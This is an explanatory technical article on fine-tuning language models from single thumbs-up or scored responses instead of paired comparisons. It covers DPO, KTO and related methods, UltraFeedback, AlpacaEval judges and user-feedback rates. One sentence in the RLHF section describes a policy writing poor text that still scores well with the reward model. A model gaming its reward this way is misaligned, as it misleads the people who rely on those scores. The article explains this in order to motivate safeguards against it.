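# Fine-tuning language models on single rated responses instead of paired comparisons

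## Why one rated response is harder to learn from than a pair

Preference fine-tuning comes late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Developers collect judgments of the model's responses, from people or from another model, and use them to make some kinds of response more probable and others less. Most methods need two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. A smaller group of methods needs only one response and a score, such as a thumbs-up, a rating out of five or the share of tests that a piece of code passes.

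Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a manual page for the training library TRL, illustrates both kinds of record with a toy prompt:

| Kind of record | Prompt | Response | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rated response | "The sky is" | "blue." | True |
| A pair | "The sky is" | "blue." and "green." | "blue." chosen, "green." rejected |

The label "True" is equivalent to a thumbs-up. In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) write such a record as a triplet (x, y, r) of a prompt, a response and a scalar reward, with r = 1 for a thumbs-up. They call a collection of triplets single-trajectory data. In reinforcement learning, a trajectory is one run of behaviour, which here is one response. A developer can split the pair above into two triplets, "blue." with True and "green." with False, but can't build a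 pair from a triplet whose prompt has no second response.

If a triplet shows that people liked a response, training should make that response more probable. How much more probable depends on how good the model's other responses to the same prompt are, and a single triplet contains no information about them.

### The training objective and its optimum

The usual pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good, often human-written, responses to prompts. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. Developers keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference policy, π_ref, and penalise the model for moving away from it during later training.

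A reward model is a separate network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a scalar reward r(x,y), an estimate of how much people would like that response. It usually learns from pairwise preference data, which determines only the differences between rewards. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and developers commonly shift the scores so that they average zero.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts these parts together. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, though, and a policy that moves far enough away can end up writing poor text that scores well. Hence the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*,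 write the goal as the policy that maximises

E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

E is the average over prompts and the policy's own responses. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over those same responses. It is zero when the policy and the reference agree and grows as they differ more. β sets the strength of this KL penalty.

This problem has an exact solution. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, part of an online course on RLHF, derives it in small steps. Fix one prompt. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one: maximise the average of r(x,y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation, of the average of

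log [ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ]

That would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not sum to one. They sum to

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

which goes by the name of partition function. Dividing the denominator by Z(x) gives a proper distribution q, and the quantity to minimise becomes KL( π ‖ q ) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy. The first is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals q, a fact known as Gibbs' inequality. So the optimal policy is q itself:

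π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with the response's reward, then rescales the results to sum to one.

Taking logarithms, multiplying by β and moving one term across gives the identity on which all the methods for single responses rest:

r(x,y) − V(x) = β · log( π⋆(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),  where V(x) = β · log Z(x)

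The logarithm on the right is the log-ratio, and β times the log-ratio is the implicit reward. V(x) is a baseline. A response should become more probable than under the reference policy if its reward exceeds V(x), and less probable if its reward is below V(x). V(x) is also the highest value of the penalised objective that any policy can reach on that prompt, which follows from setting the KL term in the derivation to zero.

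For a single record, every term in the identity except V(x) is easy to get. The label supplies r, and running the policy and the reference over the response gives the log-ratio. Computing V(x) requires Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which is too many to enumerate. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) point out in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that Z(x) is also the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the reference policy. A few samples are not enough to estimate this average, because the exponential makes rare, very high rewards account for nearly all of it. For rewards that follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10^40 samples. In that case, the responses that dominate the average have rewards around ten standard deviations above the mean, too rare for any realistic amount of sampling to find.

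### What a pair cancels

Now write the identity twice, for two responses y₁ and y₂ to one prompt, and subtract:

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β · log( π⋆(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β · log( π⋆(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) )

V(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it appears in both lines and drops out. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, turns this cancellation into a training procedure. It borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 account of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Only the difference in rewards enters, so the right-hand side of the subtraction can take its place. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l the loss is then

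−log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Every quantity here can be computed from the pair and the two models, so training needs no separate reward model or fresh responses. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the policy's implicit reward is higher for the rejected response. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO performed about as well as PPO or better. On Reddit posts, a GPT-4 judge preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting.

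Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt produce the same preferences between responses and the same optimal policy. Suppose a rater marks every answer to a medical question two points lower than equally good answers to other questions. The optimal policy does not change, because the baseline V(x) also falls by two points. Pairwise training is unaffected because the two points cancel when two answers to the same question are compared. A method that learns from single ratings has to lower its baseline for medical questions, or it will treat harsh marking as evidence of bad answers.

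The cancellation also discards information. A pair keeps the gap between two responses but not their absolute quality, so two excellent answers and two poor ones can produce indistinguishable records. Matrenok and colleagues note that when both responses are better than what the model currently writes, a pairwise loss still lowers the probability of one of them. And because the DPO loss depends only on the gap, a model can reduce it while both probabilities fall, provided the rejected response's falls faster. Lambert gives the example of a DPO run on Olmo 1B, a small open model, where the gap widened while the log-probability of the chosen responses could still drift downwards. Absolute ratings would therefore have an advantage besides being easy to collect, if the baseline were available.

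### The same thumbs-up on an easy and a hard prompt

A small example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose β = 1, a good answer earns a reward of 1, and any other answer earns 0. If the reference policy gives a good answer with probability p, the partition function is Z = p · e + (1 − p). Suppose also that p is 1/2 for one prompt and 1/20 for another.

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
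| Good answers under the reference policy | 50% | 5% |
| Z(x) | 1.859 | 1.086 |
| V(x) | 0.620 | 0.082 |
| Change in log-probability after a thumbs-up, 1 − V(x) | +0.380 | +0.918 |
| Change in log-probability after a thumbs-down, 0 − V(x) | −0.620 | −0.082 |
| Good answers under the optimal policy | 73% | 12.5% |

A thumbs-up should multiply the response's probability by about 1.46 on the easy prompt and about 2.50 on the hard one. A thumbs-down should have a larger effect on the easy prompt, reducing the probability to 54% of its old value. It should barely change the probability on the hard prompt, where the reference policy usually fails anyway. But in both cases, the record contains only a prompt, a response and a 1 or a 0.

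The thumbs-up and thumbs-down rows differ by 1 for both prompts. A pairwise loss uses only this difference, so DPO can train on a mix of easy and hard prompts without estimating their difficulty.

Setting the baseline V(x) to zero does not work. The target would then be a rise of 1 in log-probability for a thumbs-up and no change for a thumbs-down. On the easy prompt, the good answers would have a total probability of 0.5 × 2.718, or 1.359, and the bad answers would stay at 0.5. No policy can meet those targets, because the probabilities add up to 1.859, which is Z(x), when they must add up to 1. A compromise baseline for both prompts is at least possible. Halfway between their two values, it would be 0.351, and the target for every thumbs-up would be a rise of 0.649, which is too much on the easy prompt and too little on the hard one. This error is unhelpful because it gives the model the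 extra push where it already succeeds.

The contrast between the two prompts grows as the penalty weakens. Matrenok and colleagues regard β values of 0.1 or less as the useful range. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy in this example gives good answers more than 99.9% of the time on both prompts, so a thumbs-up should roughly double a response's probability on the easy prompt and multiply it by twenty on the hard one.

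With rewards of 0 and 1, all that a learner lacks is p, the reference policy's success rate on the prompt. One rated response cannot supply it, any more than one toss gives the bias of a coin. Several rated responses to the same prompt would help, but then the data would no longer be single-trajectory data. Published methods deal with the gap in four ways:

- Kahneman-Tversky Optimization and Binary Classifier Optimization share one baseline across prompts and accept some error on each.
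- Direct Reward Optimisation trains a function to predict V(x) from the prompt, alongside the policy.
- Reward Partitioning Optimization estimates the baseline from the rewards already in the dataset.
- Quantile Reward Policy Optimization changes the reward into one whose partition function has a known value.

### Offline and online training

The harm from a wrong baseline depends on where the responses come from. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, whose responses may come from an older version of the model or from a different model. Online training samples new responses from the current policy and scores them, usually with a reward model or an automatic checker. PPO is online, and DPO in its original form is offline.

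Richemond and colleagues show that in online training, where the responses come from the current policy, subtracting any function of the prompt from the reward as a baseline affects the noise in the updates but not their average. In offline training, where the responses come from another source, a wrong baseline V(x) moves the policy toward the wrong solution. Logged user ratings are offline data because the model that wrote the rated response is seldom the one being trained.

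Training can also fall between offline and online. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how many training steps pass before the model that generates the responses is updated to match the model in training. In fully online training this happens after every step, and in offline training it never happens. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with DPO on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. Accuracy on Math500, a test set of such problems, rose from 47.4% before training to 53.7% with offline DPO and 58.7% with online DPO. Updating the generating model only every hundred steps worked just as well, at 58.9%. These results are for one base model and for pairs, but they suggest that stale responses make learning harder, separately from the question of baselines.

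Offline methods survive because they are simple, stable and take little compute to repeat. In Lambert's view, DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and most labs have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. Still, some recent open models include offline stages in their training. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, from December 2025, combined DPO with Binary Classifier Optimization in a single offline stage.

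### UltraFeedback, AlpacaEval 2 and model judges

Most experiments on single-response methods share a benchmark and a dataset, UltraFeedback. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. For each instruction, they sampled responses from four models, drawn from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to small open models. GPT-4 then scored all 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A researcher can average the four scores into one scalar reward per response, or compare the responses to each instruction and obtain 340,025 pairs, so the dataset is handy for comparing single-response and pairwise methods. It also remains a default for DPO. The standard example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses a version reduced to pairs.

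UltraFeedback's ratings, however, are easier to learn from than those users give in practice. GPT-4 saw all four responses to an instruction at once when it gave the aspect scores, so each score already reflects a comparison, whereas a user who clicks thumbs-up has normally seen only one response. Some evidence suggests that this difference matters. GPT-4 also gave each response a separate overall score without seeing the others, and Cui and colleagues trained otherwise similar reward models on the two kinds of score. On human comparisons from WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, the model trained on aspect scores picked the preferred answer 65.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the model trained on overall scores. They offer two explanations for the gap, the finer aspects and the side-by-side scoring, but the experiment cannot separate their effects.

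The benchmark is AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions. The model under test and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers and returns the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's score, called its win rate, is the average of those probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

Model judges are cheap and roughly agree with people, but they have biases. In the Reddit experiment, Rafailov and colleagues had human volunteers and GPT-4 compare DPO's summaries with PPO's. The volunteers preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time when the prompt simply asked for the better summary and 54% when it also asked which was more concise, so the wording changed which method won. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive text than people do.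 On individual comparisons, it still agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

Length is the best documented of these tastes. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% with the concise instruction and 64.3% with the detailed one. They correct for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is. Setting the length difference to zero estimates what the judge would have preferred at equal length. With this correction, the two win rates are much closer, at 41.9% and 51.6%. Later papers mostly report this length-controlled win rate.

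The correction also brought the ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the Arena, found a lower correlation of 0.91 on a set of 20 top models. The lower figure is consistent with the benchmark being better at separating strong models from weak ones than at ranking models of similar quality, and competing training methods applied to one base model often produce models of similar quality.

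Win rates depend heavily on the choice of judge. Lanchantin and colleagues trained models on ordinary user prompts and scored them with two judges. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, offline DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 53.2% and online DPO reached 83.1%. With GPT-4o, they reached 38.3% and 60.1%. Online DPO scored higher with both judges, but its lead shrank from 29.9 to 21.8 points, so win rates are best compared within the same table.

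Exact reruns are also becoming impossible. AlpacaEval 2 uses gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, as its baseline, and Lanchantin's experiments use it as the GPT-4 judge. A developer replying in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice* reported that this model went offline on 26 March 2026. OpenAI lists GPT-4o for shutdown on 14 January 2027. Anyone who tests a new method against the published ones will have to retrain the old models, or at least rescore their answers with a newer judge.

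## Collecting ratings and collecting comparisons

Chatbot users normally see one response at a time and can give it a thumbs-up with one click, so ratings accumulate without anyone organising a study. A comparison needs a second response to the same prompt and someone to read both, usually a paid rater. On these grounds, Richemond and colleagues argue that single ratings are cheaper and much more abundant than comparisons. They also expect comparisons to become harder as models improve, because people struggle to tell two strong responses apart. In *KTO*, which introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) call thumbs-style feedback "more abundant, cheaper, and faster to collect".

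Neither paper gives figures for cost, time or volume, and neither team trained on ratings from live users. Richemond and colleagues used UltraFeedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues took existing pairs and treated the preferred response as a thumbs-up and the other as a thumbs-down. Measurements from other work support the claim about abundance better than the claim about cost.

### How often users rate a response

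Two papers repeat the figure that 1–3% of users give explicit feedback, but neither measured it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) takes it from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which cites a 2024 blog post by the software vendor Nebuly.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) counted how often users rated responses from Cider Chat, a coding assistant that Google built for its own engineers. Over nine weeks in 2025, a sample of 372 regular users had about 6,300 conversations and rated about 200 responses. Two papers report higher rates for BlenderBot, Meta's public research chatbot. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) covers the first weeks of its release, and *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) covers 227,000 conversations. *Sounding Board* (2018) describes a bot for Amazon's Alexa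 speakers. Amazon's system asked the user for a rating from 1 to 5 at the end of each conversation.

| System | How users gave ratings | Share rated |
|---|---|---|
| Cider Chat | Optional thumbs | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| BlenderBot, early release | Optional thumbs | About 7% of turns |
| BlenderBot, larger dataset | Optional thumbs | 4.8% of the bot's messages, 19% of conversations |
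| Sounding Board | A question at the end | 43% of conversations |

The feedback rate evidently depends on who the users are and whether anyone asks them for feedback. Engineers in the middle of a task have little reason to stop and rate a response, while many people who tried BlenderBot probably came to test it.

Even if users rate only 0.6% of responses, a service that generates ten million responses a day would collect 60,000 ratings daily, nearly the number of instructions in UltraFeedback. A start-up that generates ten thousand would collect 60. Abundance is therefore a good reason for a large provider to train on ratings, but a small developer would have few of them and may learn more from paid labels.

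These ratings are also a biased sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs from users of Anthropic's Claude, warns that people may click more often after an unusually good or bad exchange. Some prompts also attract more thumbs-downs than others, a skew that Binary Classifier Optimization is meant to correct. Users also make mistakes, or at least judge differently from other people. Crowdworkers who reviewed BlenderBot's early ratings agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. Treating a missing rating as a dislike would be worse, because crowdworkers judged 82.5% of the responses that got no reaction in the larger BlenderBot dataset to be good.

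### What a label costs

Ratings have a clear price advantage when they are free, but no clear advantage when a developer has to pay for labels. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, measured crowdworkers' time and errors on seven tasks, none of which involved language models. Workers were faster at comparing items than at scoring them on all seven tasks, in one case taking 98 seconds instead of 181, and they made fewer errors when comparing on six. The tasks in this line of work include judging distances between cities, the relevance of search results and the quality of advertising taglines (*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, 2020). Comparing two long chatbot responses takes much more reading than comparing two taglines, so the time saving may not carry over.

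When a model does the rating, the cost depends on the number of queries. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, or 0.6 cents per rating and 1.3 cents per comparison. A comparison cost about twice as much because the researchers ran each one twice, once in each order, to catch choices that depended on which response came first. The cost per query was almost the same. Ratings do save money when each prompt has many responses, since five responses need five ratings but make ten pairs.

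### What each format records

Suppose two raters score the same two responses out of 5.

| | Response A | Response B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 2 | 3 | B |
| Generous rater | 4 | 5 | B |

A comparison removes the difference in strictness, so both raters produce the same record. Scores keep that difference, so if the strict rater saw only B and the generous rater saw only A, the dataset would hold a 3 for the better response and a 4 for the worse one. With thumbs ratings, if both raters click thumbs-up for a 4 or more, the strict rater gives both responses a thumbs-down and the generous rater gives both a thumbs-up, so no label shows that B is better.

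A developer can correct for a rater's strictness by comparing each score with that rater's average. This works for paid raters who label hundreds of responses, but not for a user who has rated only one response. Predicting the baseline V(x) from the prompt does not solve the problem either, because two users with different standards may type the same question.

Scores keep the absolute quality that comparisons discard. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) notes that a score out of 100 can take a hundred values while a comparison yields a single bit, but in its experiments individual scores were often much noisier than individual comparisons. Shah and colleagues also prove that the extra values give scores no growing advantage as data accumulate. If each item has a true quality and people judge d items n times in total, the error in the estimated qualities depends on d and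 n in the same way for both formats, apart from constant factors. The better format is therefore decided by the noise in a single judgment. The proof assumes that the noise in each score is independent, but a strict rater's errors all point downwards, so real scores can be worse than the theory allows.

### Ratings and rankings of the same responses

Bansal and colleagues collected both ratings and comparisons for the same responses. Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, wrote five responses to each of 5,200 instructions. Raters scored responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Separately, they chose the better of two responses to the same instruction or called them equal. The researchers then converted the scores into rankings, counting the higher-scored response as the winner and equal scores as a tie, and checked whether these rankings agreed with the direct comparisons.

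| | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

In the study, ratings and rankings disagreed about 60% of the time. In most of these disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Reversals were less common, but they made up a third of the cases in which people named a winner in both formats.

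Some of this disagreement is ordinary noise. When the researchers compared one person's rankings with the majority ranking of three others, agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scoring the table's human figures the same way gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and rankings, so changing the format seems to cause about as much disagreement as changing the person. The comparison is rough because the two calculations combine annotators differently, but it makes the 60% less alarming.

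The format can still change what annotators pay attention to. In one example from Bansal and colleagues, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored them separately marked the dense response down for not following the instructions. In another, density raised the score and accuracy decided the comparison, so the examples do not establish a consistent bias.

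A more troubling result is that which reward model did better depended on how people judged the responses. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B generated 64 responses and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected responses against those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When they compared responses directly, Alpaca-7B's ordinary responses won 33.9% of the time, the ratings model's selections 39.2% and the rankings model's selections 45.1%. When they scored each response separately, the gains over ordinary responses were 5.0 points for the ratings model and 4.3 for the rankings model.

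A difference of 0.7 points on 553 instructions is too small to call a lead, so the rankings model's advantage disappeared rather than reversed. This is a problem for research on single-response methods because AlpacaEval 2 judges by direct comparison and, if this result generalises, favours methods that train on comparisons.

### Reward models from matched labels

Public datasets usually contain ratings or preferences, rarely both, so comparing the two formats tends to mean changing the prompts and responses too. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by collecting both from the same annotators. Each annotator scored two responses to a prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Annotators could not declare a tie, but they could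 reject both responses as too poor to compare.

Three to five people labelled most pairs, and their raw preferences agreed only moderately, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The team then kept the three closest judgments for each pair and discarded pairs where even those were far apart or where their average rounded to no preference. This left 7,118 pairs and raised kappa to 0.878. Much of the rise comes from keeping the closest judgments, which is bound to increase agreement, but the filtering does show how much work a clean set of comparisons takes.

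The team trained several reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model. A regression model learns to predict the helpfulness score. A Bradley-Terry model learns to give the preferred response in a pair the higher score. A scaled version of the Bradley-Terry model multiplies the loss on each pair by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strongly annotators preferred that response. The team tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score the better of two responses higher.

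| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

Ratings and preferences did about equally well once the preference model could use the strength of each preference. Training on both did better, and a final step that extrapolated the change in the model's weights brought the score to 94.1. Each format apparently contained information that the other lacked. For example, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

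That last figure weakens the argument that ratings will work better than comparisons as models improve. Two strong responses may be hard to compare, but a five-point scale can give them the same score. Both formats become less informative as responses get stronger, and this seems to happen sooner with ratings. In the Alpaca study, too, people's scores produced ties for 40.8% of pairs, while direct comparison produced ties for 30.9%.

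As with UltraFeedback, the annotators in this experiment saw both responses when they scored them. The results therefore compare two ways of recording a side-by-side reading, and may overstate how good ratings are when people see only one response. RewardBench also tests only which response a model scores higher, not whether the absolute scores are accurate.

Regression's clearest advantage is that its scores are meaningful on an absolute scale. They normally stay within the 0 to 4 range of the training data, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every response below 3. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.65 and could only be interpreted by comparing them with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

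### Measuring how much better

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) focuses on the strength of preferences. Ordinal data record which response is better, while cardinal data also record by how much. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only ordinal data can always find the model a developer would most prefer.

The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to a medical question, and the second gives the better response to a request for a toast. Two developers agree on which response to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data are identical, so any training method must give them the same model, which is the wrong model for one of them.

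The problem arises only if training has to do worse on some prompts to do better on others. Whitfill and Slocum found this trade-off in a DPO run, where the average loss fell but the loss on 27 of 100 validation examples ended higher than it began.

The Bradley-Terry model can infer strength of preference from comparisons if people choose a much better response more consistently than a slightly better one. Whitfill and Slocum argue that choices can be equally consistent when the stakes are very different. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake, just as nearly everyone prefers one without dangerous medical advice. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, so they can't be used to measure consistency.

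Their alternative is to ask how much an improvement is worth in money. Five labellers put a price on the difference between two responses for more than 25,000 pairs. If w is the price of moving from y₁ to y₂, the training loss is

( β · log( π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) − β · log( π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − w )²

This is still a pairwise loss, and V(x) cancels as it does in DPO. The paper therefore supports collecting better comparisons and lends little support to single ratings. Ordinal data lack the size of the gaps between responses, measured on a scale that holds across prompts. The absolute level is not needed, since adding the same amount to every reward on a prompt changes nothing. A thumbs-up has no scale, so it cannot supply the size of those gaps. Ratings out of 5 would supply it only if a point meant the same thing everywhere, and Whitfill and Slocum argue that it does not.

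In their simplest experiment, labellers could state which of two models they preferred overall, because the models differed on only three prompts. Training on prices selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. They then used each method to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the real labels. On held-out pairs, the two methods favoured the preferred response about equally often (51.6% for prices, 51.1% for DPO). Weighting each pair by its price widened the gap (56.7% against 52.8%). This weighting favours training on prices, but weighting by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave a similar gap (49.0% against 46.0%). DPO did better on differences of style (66.7% against 55.6%), which fits the claim that it gives weight to small improvements.

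The labellers never paid anything, and stated prices can differ from what people would really spend. Labellers estimated that the extra label added only 6–10% to the time for an ordinary comparison, but nobody timed them.

### Signals from users who do not rate

Most users never use the thumbs buttons, but their next message can show what they thought of a response. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of each follow-up message in Cider Chat and treated it as a rating of the previous response. About 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive, which together is more than 13 times the number of thumbs ratings. On a sample of 150 turns, the classifier matched human labels 75% of the time. Each rating applies to one response, so this is single-trajectory data, and it is mostly negative. Wang, Li and colleagues report a similar but less pronounced imbalance in WildFeedback,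 a set of real ChatGPT conversations, where automatic labels mark dissatisfaction in 12% and satisfaction in 5%.

Training on such signals has had mixed results. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' feedback helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Wang, Li and colleagues turned complaints into pairs. They asked the model being trained for an improved response, assumed it was better than the one the user had complained about, and ran DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. The length-controlled rate rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, and a warm-up on 491 pairs of original and successfully revised responses had already brought it to 42.1%. Most of the apparent gain from the complaints may therefore come from longer responses.

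Chang and colleagues looked for signals of preference in how people read. They recorded mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze while 59 crowdworkers questioned chatbots, in 695 tasks with two responses side by side and 641 with one at a time. In the side-by-side tasks, which produced the main results, reward models that used only the text predicted the preferred response about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Adding mouse and gaze data raised accuracy to 64%. The researchers attribute the low text-only accuracy to the quality of the chatbots, whose responses rarely contained errors that a non-expert would notice. This is some evidence that strong responses are hard to tell apart, though the study had no weaker chatbots for comparison.

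They then used the predicted preferences to train eight small models with a variant of DPO. A judge scored the models' responses from 1 to 10 before and after training. The average gain was 0.12 points with the text-only reward model and 0.35 with one that also used mouse movements. Adding gaze data to both reduced the gain to 0.19, possibly because webcam estimates of gaze are noisy. Mouse data would also be far easier than gaze data for a chatbot provider to collect, although the researchers warn that companies could do so without users' consent.

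Even the study's "pointwise" result involves a comparison. The model predicted whether a user preferred the current response to the previous one, and its accuracy rose from 52% to 63% on 248 samples. The workers also rated individual responses on a five-point scale, but Chang and colleagues have not yet analysed those ratings, so their results don't show whether mouse movements can predict the score of a single response.

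## Kahneman-Tversky Optimization: learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a model on responses rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without paired responses or a reward model. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain outcomes. The papers that introduced Binary Classifier Optimization, Direct Reward Optimisation and Reward Partitioning Optimization use KTO as a baseline.

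### Gains and losses from a reference point

According to prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, such as their current wealth. Tversky and Kahneman offered people monetary gambles and asked what certain sum they would accept instead. In 1992 they fitted the answers with a value function, where z is the outcome and z₀ the reference point:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α  for gains

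v(z) = −λ · (z₀ − z)^α  for losses

The median values were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. Because α is below 1, each extra dollar matters less the further the outcome is from the reference point. Because λ is above 1, losses hurt more than equal gains please, which is known as loss aversion. With these values, winning $200 is worth about 106, winning $100 about 58, and losing $100 about −129. A typical person would therefore refuse a coin toss that pays $200 or costs $100, even though it is worth $50 on average. (This leaves out another part of the theory, on how people misjudge probabilities.)

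Ethayarajh and colleagues apply the idea to language models by treating the log-ratio as the outcome. They argue that DPO already has this structure, with the rejected response as the reference point for the preferred one. An early experiment encouraged them to drop pairs. They ran a version of PPO on a fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for preferred responses and −1 for rejected ones. It performed as well as DPO on six of seven models and worse only on the largest, Llama-30B.

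### The loss

Write ρ(x,y) for the log-ratio, log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). The KTO loss for a single record is

λ_D · [ 1 − σ( β · (ρ(x,y) − z₀) ) ]  for a thumbs-up

λ_U · [ 1 − σ( β · (z₀ − ρ(x,y)) ) ]  for a thumbs-down

The reference point z₀ is KL( π ‖ π_ref ) for the prompt, which is the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses. KTO therefore in principle compares a response with everything the policy might write, whereas DPO compares it with one rejected alternative.

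KTO replaces prospect theory's power function, whose exponent made training numerically unstable, with the logistic function σ. Like the power function, σ is S-shaped, steepest at the reference point and flatter on both sides. β controls how quickly the curve flattens. In practice, it limits how far the policy drifts from the reference policy, much as in DPO, although the KTO loss has no separate KL penalty.

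KTO weights desirable responses by λ_D and undesirable responses by λ_U, both of which are 1 by default. When one label is more common, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that the thumbs-up examples have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the thumbs-down examples. With ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. They suggest favouring the thumbs-down examples for tasks such as preventing toxic output. For ratings on a scale, they suggest treating scores above a threshold as desirable and giving extreme scores more weight.

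The psychology behind KTO supports its loss function only loosely. People weigh losses more than twice as heavily as gains, but the weights recommended for KTO favour gains. The weights also depend on a response's label, not on whether the response falls above or below the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that people almost certainly judge text differently from money. The case for KTO therefore depends on how well it trains models.

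During training, z₀ counts as a constant, so no gradient passes through it. The size of an update is proportional to

β · λ · σ( β(ρ − z₀) ) · [ 1 − σ( β(ρ − z₀) ) ]

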